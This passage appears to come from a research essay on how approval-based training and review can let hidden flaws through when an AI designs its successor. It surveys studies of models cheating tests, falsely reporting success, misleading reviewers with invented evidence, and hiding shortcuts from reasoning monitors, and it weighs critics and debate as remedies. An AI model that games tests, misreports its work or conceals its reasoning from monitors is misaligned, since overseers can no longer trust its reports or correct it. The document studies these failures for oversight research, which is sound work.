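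Bowkis and colleagues make an argument and don't measure whether reviewers miss agents' errors more often than human errors. They do cite developers' own reports of misbehaviour on impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had finished. These rates show that training can leave a model willing to feign success. They are weak evidence about hidden flaws, since somebody caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues describe many current errors as relatively easy to catch. One experiment they propose would measure the gap by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with an agent's help.

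A flaw that reviewers miss can also spread. At present, people mostly decide how to measure success in alignment research, and agents try to raise the score. Once agents design the measures too, a mistake in one will affect every later project that relies on it. Such mistakes can easily come from unstated assumptions. A commenter on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes measurements that conflict because one rests on a false assumption that the researchers don't realise they are making. If the research assistant in our example helps to evaluate its own replacement, its preference for tidy results will influence the evidence about the next system.

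### Whether people can correct the error later

Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts' judgment can be poor but that repeated testing can correct it. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists widely accepted it until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905 forced them to give it up. Correction works best where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, they argue, an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, so there may be no second attempt.

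A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and still be fine. Engineers use what they learn from a fallen bridge to build the next one, and developers learn from a misbehaving chatbot what to avoid. This argument fits failures that people can see and survive, but not a failure that stays hidden until the system is powerful enough to prevent correction. Whether many visible failures will come before a hidden one like that is an open empirical question.

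For the research assistant, the answer depends on how much the laboratory entrusts to it. If staff occasionally rerun its experiments, they may discover within months that its longest reports omit failed runs. If the laboratory uses those reports to decide whether a far more capable system is safe, staff may not notice the mistake until after that system is in use.

### How an accidental flaw compares with sabotage

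Removing the oracle's stake changes which flaws are likely. A saboteur picks a flaw that does damage and then hides it, whereas selection for approval favours flaws that escape notice or make the design look better, and most of these could be fairly harmless. The expected harm therefore depends on how many approved designs have a hidden flaw and how many of those flaws are dangerous.

Suppose 40% of approved designs have a hidden flaw and one hidden flaw in 100 is dangerous. The laboratory then has a 0.4% chance of building a dangerous assistant. The risk would be the same if there were a 0.4% chance that the oracle was hostile and a hostile oracle always got a dangerous flaw past the panel. If one hidden flaw in ten is dangerous, the risk from accidental flaws rises to 4%. No one knows what fraction of hidden flaws is dangerous, and it probably varies greatly between a specification for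 a tool that summarises papers and one for a system that runs a laboratory's experiments.

Accidental flaws also tend to be easier to discover after construction than deliberate ones. Review selects for flaws that escape the panel's tests, but use will involve many situations the panel never tested. A saboteur would try to keep the flaw hidden during use as well, and to have it take effect when it could do the most harm.

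However, selecting for approval can favor dangerous designs. If a safety measure makes the assistant slower or its reports harder to read, a panel that can't see its value will prefer designs without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved this result for quantities missing from an objective, and it can make a design harmful without anyone intending harm. A flaw that removes signs of trouble from the assistant's reports is especially likely to win approval, and it makes other flaws harder to find later.

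The accidental flaw closest to sabotage is one in the successor's goals. Even with a disinterested oracle and a careful panel, the chosen specification could produce an assistant with goals its builders don't share. That assistant would have a stake of its own and could deliberately hide its aims. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets two conditions for handing safety work over to AI systems. They must not be scheming, and they must be good enough at key tasks, including aligning the next generation. An oracle that isn't scheming but isn't good enough at alignment could mistakenly design a successor that fails both conditions.

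## What happens when language models are trained on approval

The closest systems to such an oracle in which researchers have both optimised for approval and measured the result are language models doing ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a story or writing a short program. Unlike an oracle's design for a successor, their answers are short, and somebody already knows which ones are right. This limits the comparison, but it also lets researchers count how often reviewers accept a wrong answer, which a laboratory can't do with the specification of an AI it hasn't built.

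### Training models to convince hurried reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small open models with RLHF and had people judge their answers before and after. The first model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The second wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which check its output on particular inputs.

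Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was fitted to earlier human verdicts on the same sort of answer. The other was a general model fitted to votes from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for programming, so they watched how their reviewers worked. The reviewers typically wrote and ran two or three simple tests. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as one reviewer's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more strongly than the verdicts correlated with true correctness (0.49).

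For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

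| Training signal | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models barely got better at either task. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they rose because the wrong answers became more convincing. After the model was trained on ratings of similar answers, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than guessing at random. The reviewers were still trying as hard as before. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote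 slightly more tests.

The trained reading model still invented evidence, but its inventions were more plausible. In one answer it supported a wrong claim about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which reviewers easily noticed.

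Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, although the model had no access to those tests. In one case the reviewer caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full set of tests, but not in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers gave up reading them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the errors that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

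This is close to what the shortcut example predicts. Training removed the errors reviewers usually found but left others, and some of its side effects, such as unreadable code, made those harder to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, the answers became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often.

They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the misleading programs. Such probes score 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at catching a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. A laboratory that scanned its oracle for signs of sabotage could therefore get a clean result and still receive designs with accidental flaws.

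### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, they found, as Wen and colleagues had, that the reward model's score rose during training while accuracy slipped. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

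They traced this to the code, which cut the passage off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length, to fit it into the model's limited memory. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge the shortened passages, and it found that 86–88% of them did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model under training therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

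Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work had not read the whole story either. They replied that those judges had other help in telling good arguments from bad, and that the paper doesn't mention that the limit was intentional.

They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward hacking, meaning earning a higher score without doing the task as intended.

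In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the added reasoning but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing passages cannot fully explain it. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell. This excludes runs where the score rises but accuracy stays at chance, which would be nearly as bad for a laboratory relying on the score and is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

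The programming task has milder faults. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be a more innocent explanation for the programs that reviewers found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did no new study with human reviewers. Each run with full passages took eight specialised processors about three days, and their budget didn't allow them to repeat it often. They think the effects Wen and colleagues reported are probably much too large, but they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions.

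### How much of the result survives

The experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least to the degree first reported. But the measurements of the human reviewers still hold. Whatever caused the training to turn out that way, reviewers accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even with the passage in front of them.

Nobody has measured whether reviewers would also be fooled by the model from the corrected experiment. Even if they were, its higher accuracy could greatly reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, 47% of the answers they accept are wrong. If 72% are right, only 25% of the answers they accept are wrong.

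The faults in the original code also resemble the laboratory's situation. A reward model that rates an argument without the story is in much the same position as a panel that rates a specification before anyone has built the assistant, because neither has the facts needed to judge correctly. Prototype tests give the panel some of those facts, but they don't show what the assistant will do in a week-long experiment. The two studies suggest that training on approval works well where the reviewers' evidence can show which answers are right, and goes wrong where it can't. A specification for a research assistant has aspects of both sorts, so the oracle's training would improve the aspects the panel can check and only make the others look better.

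### Which traits training makes more common

The experiments don't show in advance which flaws will spread. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition that predicts this. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the condition applies to any trait.

Training on approval weights each of the original model's outputs by e^(r/β), where r is the output's approval score and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher over the original model's outputs that have the trait than over those that lack it. It multiplies the odds that an output has the trait by the ratio of the first average to the second.

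If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and a flaw becomes more common only if drafts with it score higher on average than drafts without it. If β is small, the highest scores matter most, so a flaw can become more common even if it lowers the average score. Suppose 20% of the oracle's drafts contain a certain flaw, and every draft without it scores 5. Of the flawed drafts, 90% score 4, because the flaw usually makes a specification look confused, but 10% score 9, because it occasionally makes one look brilliant. The flawed drafts average 4.5. With β at 10, training reduces their share slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With β at 1, training raises it to 59%.

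A laboratory that tried a little training first would see the flaw become rarer and might conclude that more training was safe. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of N drafts favours traits in a similar way, but weights each draft by the fraction of drafts that score no higher than it does, raised to the power N − 1.

The condition also means that training cannot make a trait more or less common if it appears in all or none of the original model's outputs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create it, and they trace the bias behind sycophancy to the people who compare answers. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to do the same. In their experiments, many reward models scored agreement above correction, and the size of that preference predicted the direction in which the trained model's behaviour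 changed.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. Of all the models in which sycophancy doesn't rise, this method produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But somebody has to identify the trait in each answer to apply the penalty, and nobody can do that for a hidden flaw. Newer attempts to measure these pressures directly have the same limitation. For example, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to work out which parts of training make a trait more common, but someone has to choose the trait first.

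### Tests that accept the same wrong programs every time

Automated judges can be faulty too. Developers train models on programming exercises that a test suite marks, and many suites accept some wrong programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how training on such suites affects a model, and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The exercises come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project added about a hundred more tests for each problem. Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same 250 exercises, with the same computing budget, and varied only the tests. One set of copies earned reward for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang then used the extra tests to measure both sets on new exercises.

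The copies trained on the weak tests ended 0.20 percentage points behind. The data gave an upper limit of 0.75 points for the gap, below the 1.5 points that the plan had set as the largest gap that would count as harmless. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but hardly reduced the model's ability on new exercises.

Much of the extra reward still went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were real bugs, and the rest came from quirks in the tests. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, 45% and 63% of the cases were real bugs.

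The share of these wrong programs reached its long-run level within the first few training steps, then stayed flat in two of the models and declined in the third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang reads this as a sign that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests.

This is roughly what the formula for training on approval predicts for a neutral flaw, such as the rule that drops failed runs from very long logs, because a wrong program that passes the three tests scores the same as a correct one. The invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment are different because they made an answer more convincing than an honest answer would have been. On this evidence, a laboratory should worry more about flaws that improve its test results than about flaws that its tests miss.

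Zhang's experiment is small, however, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 training steps and exercises that take a few lines of code. Zhang warns against assuming the same for larger models or longer training, and cites several contrary results. Plesner and colleagues found that training can tolerate random marking errors in up to 15% of cases, because they average out. Errors that favour the same wrong answer every time don't, and when Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in arithmetic tasks, some of their models collapsed. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between passing the tests and being correct grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, and a specification for an AI system is much longer than an MBPP exercise.

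The laboratory might be able to use one of Zhang's methods. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted quite accurately which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The laboratory could likewise review a few of the oracle's early drafts far more thoroughly than usual to see which parts of the specification its ordinary review gets wrong, though this would reveal only the flaws that the more thorough review catches.

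### Punishing the shortcuts that a model mentions

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often mentions a shortcut that the answer conceals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which this evidence had started to disappear. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

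Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty covered the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty on the reasoning was probably responsible, because in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

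As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a much smaller fall than the 61% drop in wording suggests. Presumably the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but more briefly.

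The penalty was meant to select against shortcuts, but it could act only on those the grader noticed, and the grader noticed them more easily when the model mentioned them. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about it, and the second was apparently easier to learn. An oracle that revises a draft after comments can likewise remove a flaw or stop mentioning it.

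Google applied its penalty automatically throughout a training run, so the penalty had many more opportunities to change the model than a human panel reading a few dozen drafts. It also acted on the model's reasoning, whereas a panel usually sees only the finished specification. A panel that rejects a specification because of a visible shortcut also discards the shortcut, but in Google's run the penalty removed some of the warnings while the shortcuts became more common.

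A panel could cause the same problem, though. If its members read the oracle's reasoning, marked down every draft that admitted a shortcut, and trained the oracle on those marks, they would be rewarding it for leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, just as Google's penalty did. Suppose the panel catches exactly the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions. With the figures from Google's run, it would catch 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. The panel in the research assistant example needed to catch 56% to keep shortcuts from spreading, so with a little more of this training, a panel that had been reducing shortcuts could start increasing them.

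Google gave this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. OpenAI had tried such a penalty on purpose the year before. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward improved the models under light optimisation, but under heavy optimisation they learned to hide their intentions.

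A model's written reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) trained open models on programming tasks with marking the models could exploit. In some runs they added the standard penalty for drifting away from the original model. Those models learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is probably because the penalty was large for reasoning about cheating, which is very unlike what the original model would write, but small for a slight change to the final program. Developers use that penalty to keep training from distorting a model, but here it seems to have preserved the original model's appearance better than its behaviour.

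Black and colleagues also tested whether models that learn to cheat on programming tasks begin to misbehave more widely, as Anthropic had found with its own models. Their models cheated consistently but showed only inconsistent signs of wider misbehaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, which compares the two sets of experiments, lists RLHF among the remedies that worked for Anthropic, provided the safety training covered diverse situations. Training on approval can therefore repair some flaws as well as hide others, and much depends on the range of situations the reviewers check.

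Newer models may also take fewer shortcuts to begin with. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would help a laboratory using one as an oracle, because a lower starting rate leaves fewer shortcuts to spread. But in Google's run, counting the shortcuts that models admitted to could have shown an improvement while the real number rose, which is a reason to check such results against what the models produce.

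### Whether training on approval changes what a model aims at

In all of these experiments, the models could have misled people without intending to. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues, calls this bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without caring whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to depart from it. Liang and colleagues measured how closely a model's claims followed its own internal estimate of what was true, and found that they followed it less closely after RLHF. An oracle with no stake in its successor has no reason to lie about a specification, but training on approval could still make it indifferent to whether its reassurances are true.

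A model might also come to pursue approval for its own sake. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI take copies of a model from different points in its training and use invented documents to teach each copy that its grader favours one thing and that another authority, such as its users or the law, favours something else. They then observe which of the two the model tries to satisfy. If later copies lean further towards the grader, training has made the model more inclined to pursue whatever produces its reward.

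vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. One failed replication on one model leaves open how common such changes are, and the answer matters for the oracle. If training on approval only reweights the designs that the oracle already writes, the flaws in its designs will be those that it happened to make and the panel happened to like. An oracle that had learned to aim at the panel's approval could look for such flaws deliberately, even though it still didn't care what the laboratory built.

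## Using critics and opponents to find hidden flaws

If selection for approval favours flaws that nobody notices, the laboratory can use adversarial review, in which a person or model earns a reward for finding flaws in a design. Ordinary panel members are instead asked whether a specification is good, and they will usually approve one in which they see no problems.

A critic also makes the panel's work easier, because members can check the part of a long specification that the critic points to instead of searching all of it for flaws. A panel member who would never have thought to run a week-long test can confirm within minutes that a particular rule throws away failed runs once a log passes a certain length.

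### How much a critic has to catch

One shortcut was to leave failed runs out of every report. The panel had to catch it about 56% of the time at each requirement to keep it from spreading. When the panel caught it only 30% of the time, the shortcut's share grew from 20% to 49%. Adding a critic that catches half of the cases the panel misses raises the combined catch rate to 65%, and the share falls to 11% instead. A mediocre critic can therefore reverse the effect of selection if the panel already catches some of the shortcuts.

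False alarms can undo the benefit. If the critic also persuades the panel to reject 20% of ordinary drafts at each requirement over problems that don't exist, the shortcut's share ends at 19%, about where it began. The laboratory also loses almost half of the ordinary drafts that would have passed.

A critic with a blind spot can do even worse. Suppose the shortcut comes in ten equally common versions, and the critic always recognises nine of them but never the tenth. The panel catches none. Of 1,000 drafts, the critic removes all 180 that use a version it recognises. Of the 20 that use the tenth version, about 15 pass all three requirements, along with 51 of the 800 ordinary drafts. The shortcut is then in 22% of the approved designs, slightly more than the 20% of drafts that had it before the review. A critic with a 90% chance of catching any version at each requirement would have cut the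 share to 0.3%.

If the laboratory tested the critic with the blind spot on the oracle's unreviewed drafts, it would measure a catch rate of 90%, but the rate on approved designs would be zero. Armstrong's argument about extra filters therefore applies to a critic too, since the search keeps selecting designs that get past it. A critic's usefulness depends less on its average skill than on the range of flaws it looks for.

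### Models that write critiques

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out problems in summaries, and people who read these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. But even the large models sometimes seemed to recognize that an answer was wrong without writing a critique that explained why. A panel should therefore be slow to treat a critic's failure to report a flaw as evidence that a specification is sound.

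OpenAI applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). To get training examples with bugs in known places, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and write the comment they would have left if they had caught each one. The critic model then wrote its own comments on the altered code, raters compared the comments, and the researchers trained the critic on those ratings with RLHF.

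Raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of that data wasn't code.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of one person and the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how readily the critic reported bugs, but settings that missed fewer real bugs produced more false ones.

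The critic was itself trained partly on human approval, since raters scored its comments, so it could have learned to make complaints that merely look right. The inserted bugs limited this, because the raters knew of at least one real fault in each program and could check whether the critic had found it. A laboratory could plant flaws in specifications in the same way, but it would be training its critic to find flaws that its staff can already imagine.

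### Debate before a judge

When a critic works alone, nobody contradicts it if it invents a problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. Only the winner earns reward. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

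Computer science gives some reason for that hope. Suppose a judge can follow any argument of manageable length. A single adviser can help this judge only with problems whose answers have short, checkable proofs, a class called NP. With two perfect opponents, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger and that includes questions such as who would win a long board game from a given position. Checking every line of play would take far too long, but if one opponent says a move wins and the other says it doesn't, they can play out the one line they disagree about, and the judge only has to check how it ends.

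Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four, it was 48.2% and 85.2%.

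One model would defend a specification for the research assistant and another would attack it. If the attacker said the assistant drops failed runs from long logs, the defender would have to point to the passage in the specification that prevents this. The argument would soon narrow to a single rule or test that the panel could check itself.

#### Selecting for persuasion on both sides

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

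Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive through best-of-N sampling and revision after critiques, two of the processes by which approval shapes an oracle's designs, and the judges became more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, where nobody argued the other side, training on approval had led reviewers to accept more wrong answers. The debate judges probably did better because selection improved both debaters' rhetoric about equally, so its effects mostly cancelled, while a genuine quotation still helped only the side it supported.

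Other results are less encouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also made judges more accurate than they were alone on reading questions where only the debaters had the text. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the comparison with the judge alone gave mixed results.

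The laboratory's panel falls between these cases. It can read the whole specification, so a debater can't help just by quoting from it. But the panel can't foresee everything the assistant would do, so a debater that worked out one bad consequence and described how to reproduce it would give the panel new information.

#### When the reviewers are weaker than the oracle

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives both ratings like those of chess players. It estimates how often the overseer would win against a system rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect about ten points out of eleven. With the best arrangement found, in which trusted models help to oversee stronger ones in several steps, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5%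 in the party game Mafia, 10.0% at finding weaknesses hidden in code, and 9.4% in war games.

The code game is the closest of these to reviewing a specification, and 10% is far below the 56% that the shortcut example requires. However, the stronger system in that game was trying to get its flaw past the overseer. A disinterested oracle's flaws would be accidental and should be easier to find, though how much easier depends on how strongly earlier rounds of approval have selected for flaws that reviewers miss.

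*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reviews work showing that debate lets a limited judge check complex claims with much less effort than solving the problems independently would take. It also covers extensions to unequal debaters and to the amount of human input required. The paper describes a gap in the guarantees, since a debater can stay honest and follow every rule but still pursue a hidden objective by leaking information through the transcript.

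Even if a laboratory's oracle has no stake in the successor, the debaters are additional AI systems, and one of them might have a stake. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. Besides success at the debate game, their argument requires that skill at debate implies honesty, that the system stays honest after deployment, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The last assumption may not hold for a successor built from an approved specification, since a single serious flaw could make it dangerous.

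### Training the checker against a cheat

The prover-verifier game uses an opponent to improve the checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

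In each round, the provers learned to convince the current verifier, and then the researchers used the answer key to train the verifier on the new solutions. The verifier therefore learned from the tricks the sneaky prover had used to fool it. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder for people to check, so the training had to reward legibility separately. But the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone.

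This method aims to reduce the false positive rate through training, which is what the laboratory needs. Its weakness is that someone must already know which answers are wrong, as the researchers always did in the mathematics experiment. If the laboratory asked its oracle for a sneaky specification, it would have to confirm that the specification was really flawed before training a checker on it, which is the original problem. Reddy M and Karmakar met a simple form of this difficulty when they requested subtly wrong code and much of it worked.

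The laboratory could start with flaws that prototypes can reveal and hope that the checker's skill extends to flaws that they cannot. The mathematics experiment does not show whether it would. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, which is a warning that an oracle that has practised both roles can produce more convincing flaws. The laboratory would have to be sure that the oracle played the sneaky role only in training.

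### Arguments too long to refute

Debate depends on an honest debater being able to point to the mistake in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described arguments for which this is impossible. A debater breaks its case into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither side can tell which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still not know which step to attack.

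Suppose the oracle argues that its specification will never lose experimental data, and supports this with 100 statements about how particular components behave under particular conditions. Each looks plausible, so the judge can't tell whether all 100 are true or one is false. The attacker knows that something is wrong, perhaps because similar designs have lost data before, but would have to guess which statement is false. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Whenever it is wrong, the judge sees an honest-looking argument survive an attack.

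If long, intricate arguments survive attack more often than short ones, then selecting the designs that win debates will favour designs defended by long, intricate arguments. This can happen even if the oracle has no stake in the outcome and doesn't deliberately make its arguments hard to attack.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the mistake. One player, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each a probability. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

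In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 statements a probability of 99%. If the statements are independent, the whole argument is then only 37% likely to be correct, so the estimator has cast doubt on it without identifying the bad statement. To defend the argument, the prover must show that some statement's probability should be above 99%. But the prover can't locate the mistake either, so it has no reliable way to pick a statement that the estimator rated too low.

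Uncertainty can also harm honest arguments. If the estimator had given each statement 99.5%, the whole argument would have been 61% likely, and at 98.5%, 22% likely. No one can judge statements about software that precisely, so a long argument whose conclusion depends on half a percentage point is a poor guide even if it is correct. The method therefore requires stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the verdict.

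Without stability, the protocol may fail to confirm a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument by a dishonest prover. The laboratory would therefore reject some sound specifications, which is better than accepting flawed ones and usually tolerable because the oracle can draft more.

The theorem's guarantee assumes skilled players, and training may not produce them. The honest side also needs computing power comparable to its opponent's, and the judge must be right about the small claims at the end. If the whole panel shares a false belief about what a test result implies, the estimator will be rewarded for agreeing with the panel.

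### Critics that miss the same things

A critic is most likely to share the oracle's blind spots when the two systems are similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how similar language models are by comparing their mistakes. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

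"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' capability. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Both findings are bad for adversarial review, because a laboratory would naturally choose the most capable critic available, and that critic might share the most mistakes with the oracle.

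Using a critic from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

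Adding critics helps less when they miss the same flaws. If each critic misses 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, three critics together will miss less than 1%. But if half of each critic's misses are flaws that every current model misses, adding critics can't bring the figure below 10%. After repeated selection, those flaws will make up a growing share of the ones that remain, as with the tenth version of the shortcut.

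People probably share fewer blind spots with an oracle than another model does, which is a reason to keep them in the review even if they catch fewer flaws. A weak reviewer who catches flaws the critic always misses can add more than a second strong critic.

### How well reviewers judge safety research

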